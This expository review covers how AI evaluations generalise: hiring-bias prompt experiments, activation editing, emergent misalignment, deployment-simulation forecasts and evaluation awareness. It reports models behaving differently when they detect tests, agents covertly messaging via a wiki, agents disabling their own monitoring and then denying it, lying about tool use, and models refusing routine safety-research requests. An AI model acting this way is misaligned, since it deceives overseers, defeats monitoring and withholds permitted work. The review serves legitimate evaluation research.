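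Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at successive stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The later versions favoured the grader over the user more often. This largely answers the objection that the tendency was contrived, because o3 is a large commercial model and nobody had deliberately trained it to behave this way. However, the conflict between grader and user was artificial. The experiment also compared stages of one run rather than runs with more and less varied training, so it does not test the prediction about variety. It also does not show how often released models, which go through safety training as well, would favour the grader.

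## Prompt experiments: language models that pass in one context and fail in another

The hospital studies tested a finished model on new patients, and the training experiments changed how a model was made. Language models allow a simpler test, in which researchers keep the model fixed and change only the text around the task. If the model's behaviour then changes consistently, the new text must have caused the change.

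Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran such a test on hiring decisions. Earlier researchers had found that simply telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove racial and gender bias. Karvonen and Marks got much the same result with equally simple prompts, but the instruction was no longer enough when the prompt described a real company.

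### Paired résumés and four instructions

The method comes from labour economics, where researchers send employers pairs of applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's identity. Karvonen and Marks gave each of 111 real information technology résumés names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman. They told the model to act as a screening agent and answer yes or no on whether to interview the candidate.

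Bias here is the demographic parity gap in interview rates. The paired candidates have identical qualifications, so the usual objection to that measure, that the groups may really differ, doesn't apply.

Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias: a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, a long warning against discriminating in either direction, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a set of equal opportunity principles. Karvonen and Marks tested each instruction separately and reported the average gap across the four. Each test had roughly 220 pairs, so one changed decision changes the gap by almost half a percentage point.

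The more realistic prompts added a company's name and text from its careers page, and some also added a rule to accept only candidates in about the top 10 percent. The table gives results for four open-weight models on prompts with Meta's text and no top-10-percent rule. A positive gap means Black candidates got more interviews. The editing column refers to a method explained below.

| Model | Race gap, simple prompt | Race gap, Meta's text | Race gap, Meta's text and editing |
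|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

The 11.6-point figure for Mistral Small is the "up to 12%" that Karvonen and Marks report. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had average race gaps of about 1 point or less with the simple prompt and 6.6 to 8.9 points with Meta's text. The gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women. GPT-4o had not really passed even with the simple prompt, where it already favoured women by almost 4 points.

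### How the company text changed the decisions

The average hides how badly a developer could go wrong in choosing an instruction. With the simple prompt, the short legal reminder was the best of the four instructions for Mistral Small, leaving no race gap. With Meta's text, the same reminder left a gap of 14.4 points. The long warning then worked best for Mistral Small, with a gap of 4.1 points, but it left a gap of 10.8 points in Gemini. So results with the simple prompt were a poor guide to the right instruction, and the best instruction for one model was not the best for another.

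Mistral Small's lower recommendation rate might explain a small part of the change in its gap. The model recommended 87 percent of candidates with the simple prompt, which left little room for a gap, and 40 percent with Meta's text. If its scores follow a bell curve and the company text only raised the score needed for a recommendation, a gap of 2 points at the higher rate would become about 3.5 points at the lower one, far short of 11.6. Claude Sonnet 4 provides more direct evidence that the text can widen the gap without lowering the acceptance rate. It accepted about 82 percent of candidates with a gap of 7.5 points in one test with Meta's text, and 79 percent with a gap of half a point in one without it.

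Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps. They deleted it and tested the commercial models again, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Text from Palantir for a job in Texas also led the models to favour Black and female candidates. The cause remains unclear, but the simple prompt may have looked more like a test, and models sometimes behave differently when they recognise one.

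The parts of the prompt also interacted, so a tester who tried each addition separately could not have predicted their combined effect. When the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the race gap with Meta's text almost disappeared in Gemini but was still 3.9 points in GPT-4o. Adding the top-10-percent rule raised Gemini's gap to 7.4 points and GPT-4o's only to 4.6.

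### Reasons that leave out race and gender

A model's written reasoning can fail to reveal bias in its decisions. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for relevant words and had GPT-4o review it, in conditions where the decisions were measurably biased. Neither check found any mention of race or gender.

They then examined Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had trained to reason at length before answering. In a setting where the model favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's identity, and its reasoning never mentioned this. One résumé described about 20 years of military computing work. For "Tamika Williams", the model treated the experience as transferable and recommended an interview. For "Todd Baker", it counted the military background against him and rejected him. Chance could explain a single reversal, but not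 a pattern of reversals that favours the same groups.

Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so a reviewer can see the bias only by comparing nearly identical applications, and real applicants don't come in such pairs. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes software that makes these comparisons automatically. It generates a list of features that might influence a model, alters them in the inputs, and looks for effects missing from the model's stated reasoning. Across seven models, it again found effects of race and gender in hiring, along with effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing that researchers had not found by hand.

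Asking for an explanation may also amplify bias, according to *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on anonymised résumés written for Singapore. Models could infer ethnicity from the languages a candidate listed, and hobbies and activities gave clues about gender.

### Editing the model's internal activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. Each layer of a language model represents each piece of a prompt as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

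The researchers began with synthetic decision scenarios that an earlier team had written. At each layer, they averaged the activations for scenarios about White people and, separately, for scenarios about Black people. They took the difference between the two averages, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation to give noisy coordinates less weight, and rescaled the result to length 1 to get a direction, u. They then measured where each group's average lay along u and called the midpoint b.

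When the model later reads a résumé, the method replaces every activation v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction. Suppose the White average lies at 5 and the Black average at 3, so that the midpoint is 4. An activation at 4.7 then moves to 4, and nothing at right angles to u changes. After the edit, all activations have the same position along u, so that position no longer carries information about race. The researchers apply the edit at every layer and every piece of text, and include a second direction for gender. A cruder version, which moved activations to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

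Editing reduced the average gaps to typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. These averages slightly understate the remaining bias, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. After editing, Gemma-3 12B favoured Black candidates by 0.5 to 1.8 points under three of the four instructions and White candidates by 2.7 points under the fourth, for an average gap of 0.2. Under one instruction, the same model still favoured women by 5.4 points.

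More impressively, directions taken from synthetic scenarios also worked on real résumés and with text from a second company, General Motors. They worked even when the résumés had no names and the only cue was membership of a college's alumni group. Mistral Small had favoured members from two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, over members from Georgetown and Emory by 7.6 points. After editing, it favoured the Georgetown and Emory members by 1 point. This result is also the best evidence that the model had been reacting to race and not to the colleges' prestige.

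Editing lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general ability, by between 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. An employer might care more that, with Meta's text, editing raised the share of candidates whom Gemma-3 12B recommended from 53.5 to 67 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. That can't explain this increase, because the new rate is higher than the model's earlier rate for either Black candidates (59 percent) or White ones (48 percent). The edit made the model treat the groups more equally, but it also changed the standard for all candidates.

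Editing requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the open-weight models. An employer who uses a commercial model can at least remove names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that, in a Japanese setting, telling five models to ignore gender failed in every model, but removing the name nearly eliminated the preference for women. Withholding information seems more dependable than telling a model not to use it. Similarly, X-ray models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at new hospitals. But the résumés from Singapore show how much information can remain after the name is removed.

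### A decoding method under milder shifts

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, also limit what a model can use, but they intervene when it chooses its next word. The model processes two copies of the prompt, one of which has words such as "Latino" or "he" masked. For each possible next word, the method blends the two scores:

blended score = (1 − λ) · score with the full prompt + λ · score with the masked prompt

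A λ of about 0.6 worked well for most of the models. The method then allows only words that are probable enough under both the blend and the masked prompt. Fayyazi and colleagues set the cut-off using held-out text, so that the allowed words include the correct next word about 90 percent of the time.

In tests with LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, the method's demographic parity gap was 0.06 on prompts like those used to set the cut-off, 0.07 on prompts in a new style and 0.08 on prompts about new topics. The allowed words included the correct one in 91 percent of cases on the original kind of prompt, 88 percent with the new style and 87 percent with the new topics.

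In theory, the loss here should be small. Kaur's limit ρ on how many times more common an input can become also applies to this method, so the 10 percent error rate can rise to at most 10ρ percent. Fayyazi and colleagues estimated ρ at 1.4 for the new topics, so the error rate should be at most 14 percent and the share at least 86 percent. The actual share was 87 percent.

However, the guarantee covers the allowed words, not the parity gap, which grew by a third. Fayyazi and colleagues ran this test on only one model and did not compare it with the same model without their method. The result is also compatible with the hiring experiments, because a ratio of 1.4 describes a mild shift. A company's careers page may be a kind of text that the original test never included, which would make the ratio infinite and the guarantee empty.

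### Emergent misalignment and distance from the training prompts

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and accidentally discovered that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from narrow harmful training to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". Because of it, testers can't assume that problems will stay in the domain where the training went wrong.

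In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the spread follows a pattern. They fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They asked each model 822 questions that real users had put to chatbots, chosen because a harmful answer was possible. Another language model scored the answers from 0 for harmless to 100 for evil.

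The researchers also measured how far each question was from the training data by comparing the model's activation for the question with its average activation for the training prompts, both taken before any harmful training. The further away a question was, the less harmful the answers tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations, compared with −0.07 for the same models without the harmful training.

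This correlation overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which removes much of the noise. For each model, they also report the correlation from the layer where it was strongest, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

Distance is worse at predicting the effects of small changes in wording. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the average score could shift by 50 points or more. Distance did not reliably predict these shifts, or those caused by paraphrasing. A direction fitted to the harmful models' scores did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75, but a tester can fit it only after measuring the harm on hundreds of questions.

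Changing the format of the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, while keeping the same content also cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. Li and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, whereas removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3 percent. Activation editing transferred well in the hiring experiments, but this result shows that it does not always do so.

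Harmless fine-tuning can produce a similar pattern. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model to match the spread of Americans' answers to opinion surveys, and the improvement carried over best to related topics. But a version trained on answers from a game show lost some of its creative ability, which testers would be unlikely to check.

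Testers who have the harmful training data and access to the model's activations can reasonably use distance to decide where to look first. They can't use it to certify distant questions as safe, because some answers to those questions may be very harmful even if the average score is low.

### A fairness score needs its prompts

In the hiring results, Mistral Small's race gap is 2 points with one prompt and nearly 12 with another, so it is hard to say how biased the model is. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) argue in *Position* that no one can reproduce or compare fairness scores for generative models unless the testers disclose the prompts and settings they used.

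In one experiment, researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four kinds of text and counted how often stereotyped words appeared. For the group with the highest rate, these words appeared in 6.5 percent of job-applicant descriptions, 23 percent of stories, 13 percent of notes on workplace incidents and 4 percent of personnel memos. If an auditor flags any rate above 5 percent, the model fails for every group in stories and passes for every group in memos.

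A group's overall rate depends on the mix of cases, as with patients at different clinics. Suppose its rate is 4 percent in memos and 23 percent in stories. If 90 percent of users ask for memos and the rest for stories, the overall rate is 5.9 percent. If the shares are reversed, it is 21.1 percent.

The example is stronger evidence about the level of stereotyping than about unequal treatment. Every group exceeded the limit in stories, so much of the variation must come from stories containing more stereotyped words about everybody. With all the prompts pooled, the groups differed by at most about 6 points on any measure. The hiring experiments support the argument better because the gap between groups changed with the prompt.

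Vladimirova and colleagues accept that all evaluations of generative models depend on prompts, but argue that fairness results are especially sensitive to them, because a small change can turn a finding of parity into one of disparity even when average performance stays the same. They propose a "Fairness Card" that lists the prompts, sampling settings, groups and scoring method, and how often the model refused each group. They admit that a company could still choose prompts that make its model look fair. Disclosure would let others notice that choice, but it would not show which prompts people actually use.

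### From simulated hiring to real hiring

Karvonen and Marks's experiments isolate a cause better than the hospital studies do, because the researchers could change just one paragraph of the prompt. With the skin model in Colombia, the patients, diseases and photographs all changed at once. The experiments show convincingly that an instruction can work in one prompt and fail in another.

They are much weaker evidence about the size of the bias in actual hiring. The résumés came from one occupation, the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and developers have since replaced most of the models. Later audits also disagree about the size and even the direction of bias:

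- Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of applications each. The only model from 2023 favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points. Later models either had no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by at most 3 points. The researchers used one prompt throughout, with no text about company culture, so the smaller gaps don't show that newer models are more robust to context.
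- *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports that changing demographic cues altered only 2.2 percent of decisions on average across 11 models, which is within the noise. A gap of 12 points would require at least 12 percent of decisions to change, so gaps that large can't have been typical under those prompts.
- Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries and found that the estimates favoured men by 1 to 3 percent in every test. Part of this came from wording, since the men's résumés used adjectives such as "decisive" and the women's used ones such as "empathetic". With the wording held equal, male names and pronouns still raised the estimates in three of four models that were playing an ordinary recruiter.

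A model could thus favour women when it selects people for interview and men when it suggests pay, and an audit of only one of these decisions would miss the bias in the other.

The effect of a biased recommendation also depends on whether people follow it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment with 528 participants in which people followed a biased model's hiring recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. Court cases may provide evidence from real use. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to large employers, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Karvonen and Marks found the opposite of the alleged bias on race and sex.

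An employer can test its system without waiting for the outcome by resubmitting real applications with only the names and pronouns changed, using the exact prompt the system uses. The result would apply to that employer's applicants and that prompt, and the employer would have to repeat the test whenever someone edited the prompt or the vendor updated the model.

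## Release forecasts compared with behaviour in deployment

Developers can also test a chat assistant on real inputs before releasing it. In July 2026, Williams and colleagues described a way to do this for ChatGPT. They took users' conversations with one model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted the replies that broke the rules. They then compared those counts with how the newer model behaved with real users. Most safety tests are never checked this way because they don't produce a rate that can be compared with real use.

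### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. The testers draw user messages at random from recent traffic with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real service.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
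4. The testers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and another model uses it to label every reply. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label the new model's replies to real users, and the testers compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data, and left out business accounts, coding agents and chats with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

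All the rates measure flagged replies, and the same grader labels both the simulated and the real ones. If it misses some kind of deception, the forecast and the observed rate will both be too low and may still agree. Some honesty categories also depend on the model's written reasoning, because a grader can tell that a model knowingly stated a falsehood only if the reasoning shows that it knew.

### Successes and failures

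The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

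The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming that the rate would stay at GPT-5.2's level would have been much more accurate.

A decision about release may only require knowing whether a behaviour will become more or less common. When a behaviour's real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. Williams and colleagues also compared simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For the nine kinds of harmful content those tests cover, simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent) and the difficult prompts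 in 7 (54 percent).

That advantage comes from five cases, since both methods were right in seven and wrong in one. Three of the five concern extremist content, where none of the four models gave unsafe replies to the difficult prompts, so those prompts could not indicate a change. The simulated rates for extremism were also very low. In one case the rate rose from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000, a difference of about one reply if the simulation used roughly 200,000 conversations. The 92 percent figure probably overstates the method's accuracy a little.

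Before release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change by 1.5-fold or more, and can only go by the size of the forecast change. In the paper's rounded figures for harmful content, simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of 27 cases, and the direction was right in 10 of them. Where the real change was smaller than 1.5-fold, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9, both close to chance.

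Forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a log scale across 20 behaviours and three releases. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that ranks fabrication well above extremism will score highly. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

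Williams and colleagues' main statistical test compared the same two methods. If graders flag K of N real replies, a forecast rate p receives the penalty

−[ K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p) ] / N

which is lower when the forecast made the outcome less surprising. Simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher (P = 0.66). It therefore did not beat the assumption that nothing changes. Common behaviours dominate this average. The poor forecast for fabricated facts cost the simulation slightly more than it gained from the good one for lying about tools, and without fabricated facts it would have come out ahead. A reader who cares mostly about rare and serious failures will learn little from the average either way.

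Simulation did better than rates estimated from the difficult prompts, with a lower penalty in 6 of 9 categories (P = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmatory.

The results for earlier models are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulator more realistic and registered the main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts did not significantly outperform either simpler method.

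The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when Williams and colleagues later ran it on a simulated release of that model. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

### Changed traffic or an unfaithful simulator

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different messages, which is a distribution shift, or because the simulator doesn't reproduce the real service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator again, this time on conversations from its own deployment. Call the resulting rate the rerun. Then

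forecast / observed = (forecast / rerun) × (rerun / observed)

The first ratio compares GPT-5.4's rate on GPT-5.2's conversations with its rate on its own conversations, both in the same simulator, so it reflects changed traffic. The second compares GPT-5.4's rate in the simulator with its rate in the real service on the same traffic. If the forecast were 10 per 100,000, the rerun 20 and the observed rate 80, changed traffic would account for a factor of 2 and the simulator for a factor of 4. One error can also raise the forecast while the other lowers it, so that they partly cancel.

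The simulator caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a technical difference in how the simulator and the live service generated replies, which they have since fixed.

The shift here was mild, which may explain why the result differs from those of the hospital studies, where changes in the patients and images did so much damage. People were using the same product a few months later, with a closely related model. Williams and colleagues warn that their results provide no evidence about a model with new abilities that people would use in new ways. Even within one model's deployment, misbehaviour rates changed from week to week, typically by more than they changed between consecutive models. OpenAI's updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that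 precede every conversation, may have caused some of this variation.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model invent the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed a third model a real and a simulated session and asked which was real. At first, it chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original session, the matching version of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only network services. This result doesn't guarantee that an agent would misbehave equally often in real and simulated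 sessions.

### Public conversations and rare failures

Outside auditors don't have the developer's recent private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64 percent of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. Auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error on the honesty categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant. Public data therefore give a rough idea of misbehaviour rates in ordinary chat, but nobody has shown that they do so for agents or for other companies' models.

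More data of the same kind won't reveal very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of containing it, in line with the earlier bound on unseen failures. Their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations supports only the claim that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit finds every behaviour that appears at least ten times.

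One proposal is to oversample conversations in which failures are more likely and then correct for the oversampling. This would help with failures that old conversations can provoke, but not with those that only a new ability makes possible.

### Recognising a test

Another advantage of tests built from real conversations is that they look like real use. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of traditional tests, it labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts as tests, compared with only 5.38 percent of the real conversations. Obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", made the traditional tests easy to recognise. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or asking for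 help with schoolwork.

In 1.2 to 26.8 percent of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 also mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. In simulated deployment, all three of the study's measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real deployment.

That comparison used GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues a conversation that its predecessor began, and the mixture of the two models' text may be detectable. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that which model wrote a real transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in how test-like other models judged it to be. Regenerating up to the last nine messages with another model did not remove the effect.

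*EvalDetectBench*, a joint project of the research programme LASR Labs and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests how well models can distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, where guessing would score 0.5. In each company's family of models, the newest scored highest. The benchmark measures what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted.

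The institute's researchers have also tried to build tests that are harder for models to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Another language model played the users and the tools. A model might recognise such a test from the environment, such as an implausible tool response, or from the task itself.

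To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues summarised tasks from records of their own staff's work with a coding assistant and reran them in the simulator. They showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time, and most of the others did worse than chance. With ordinary tasks, the simulated environment therefore gave models few clues that they were being tested. The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests, often remarking on how sensitive the situation was.

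Souly and colleagues argue that this second kind of recognition undermines a test less, because if a model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, its behaviour in the test is still representative. The reasoning is sound, but they had no real transcripts of such high-stakes work, so they could not check whether the simulated version was equally convincing there.

Smaller open-weight models are worse at telling tests from real requests. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 of them, and 24 did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Much of the models' performance came from sensitivity to format. On prompts where real requests could look like exam questions and tests could look like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622, and some of the stronger models dropped to about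 chance.

### Recognition that leaves no trace in the reasoning

Developers usually monitor evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions it. This count can be badly misleading, because it can fall while the model gets better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK institute of two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned unprompted that it might be being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent.

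Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six open-weight models. A simple classifier using the internal activity at each model's best layer could distinguish test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies to test prompts contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the classifier's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the reply would contain such a sign.

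Reading a model's awareness of a test directly from its internal activity would help, but researchers rarely know whether the model recognised the test, so they can't check such readings. To get around this, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for predicting the sign from the model's activity before the sign appeared. The best method in each family had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, and did no better than chance on at least one set.

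The section sign is an imperfect label because it seems to track exam format more than testing in general. The model added it to nearly all multiple-choice exam questions but to only 5 percent of the prompts in a standard set of harmful requests. The poor results are still discouraging, because exam format is an unusually easy cue.

### Behaving differently because of it

A model's ability to recognise tests distorts their results only if the model behaves differently when it recognises one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the conversations it classifies as real and 0.1 percent of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99 percent of tests and mistakes 5 percent of real conversations for tests, its rate of misbehaviour will be about 0.11 percent in testing and 0.96 percent in real use.

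The best evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour comes from experiments that change this awareness and keep the task the same. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described several in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and inserting it reduced such behaviour. Hobbhahn also cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing less and misbehave more. These results suggest that some models score better on safety tests than they would if they believed the situation was real. However, suppressing a feature may have side effects, and a model less alert to suspicious content might misbehave more for that reason alone.

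Removing mentions of testing from a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily stop it from behaving differently in tests. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to annotate their code more often in tests than in real use. When the researchers regenerated the reasoning until it contained no mention of testing, the difference persisted, at 7 percent in one model and 65 percent in another. Because they had trained the habit in deliberately, the result shows that behaviour can depend on unspoken recognition of a test, but doesn't show that it usually does.

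Other studies found small or inconsistent effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite research on open-weight reasoning models in which inserting or removing statements about testing barely changed the answers. Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2 percent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the reply, and to 12.2 percent when it said that the situation was real. Models that behaved well only when watched should have complied more often when told that the situation was real than when told about the grader.

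Some of the inconsistency may depend on the kind of test that a model's reasoning describes. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its limits. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model look more or less safe, and a tester can't correct a score for it without knowing the direction of its effect. Nayan and colleagues found that how well a model detected tests mostly didn't predict other measures of awareness. The one robust exception was that models that were better at detecting tests changed their behaviour less when the framing of a request changed.

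Souly and colleagues' sabotage study found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. The Claude models could tell the test scenarios from ordinary work, which weakens the result. It is still some evidence, because nobody has shown that recognising the scenarios stopped them from committing sabotage. Refusals did carry over from the test to real work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 also refused two requests for help with the researchers' own project, one of which was to format the text of the test scenarios.

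### Published incidents of agent misbehaviour

Some failures become known only because a company or a journalist reports them. In September 2026, Fortune revealed that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had known for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI replied, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it had seen "early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways" before and had considered the wiki incident similar to cases it had already shared. It added that neither it nor other AI researchers had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, testing or use.

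OpenAI promised a framework for such reports and published six under that framework later that month (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one had then denied doing so, according to ABC News (2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

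Each report shows that such a failure can happen, but omits the number of tasks, which is needed to calculate a rate. Six incidents in 10,000 tasks would be 60 per 100,000, and six in 100 million would be 0.006 per 100,000. The number of incidents is also uncertain. The wiki case reached the public through a journalist, so the cases OpenAI had chosen to publish were incomplete. If OpenAI publishes more next year, the cause could be worse models, more agents at work, better monitoring or a lower threshold for disclosure.

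Larger collections have the same limitation. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases from several sources in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and 25 of them involved both overstepping the task and deception. People are more likely to notice and record strange or deceptive cases, so these figures don't show that agents deceive people in over half of their failures.

Incidents are more useful for deciding what to test. OpenAI built new tests from the failures of its long-running model. Other developers could do the same with a published incident if the report describes the task, tools and instructions closely enough to reproduce it. They could then run the situation many times with their own agents and measure how often they fail, though they would still need to know how often the situation arises in real use.

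## How far fairness failures bear on alignment

Models that treated groups equally in one hospital, or with one prompt, have failed to do so in others. Anyone who takes this as a warning about alignment is relying on four premises:

1. Some models that were fair where researchers tested them were unfair elsewhere.
2. At least some of these failures came from the rule that the model had learned, and not only from a change in the people it assessed.
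3. Training leaves open which aim an AI system learns, much as it leaves open which rule a classifier learns.
4. Alignment is at least as hard to verify as fairness.

If all four premises are true, passing an alignment test in one setting is weak evidence of alignment in another, unless there is a separate reason to expect the behaviour to carry over. Direct measurements in hospitals and on hiring prompts establish premise 1, but the other three are open to dispute.

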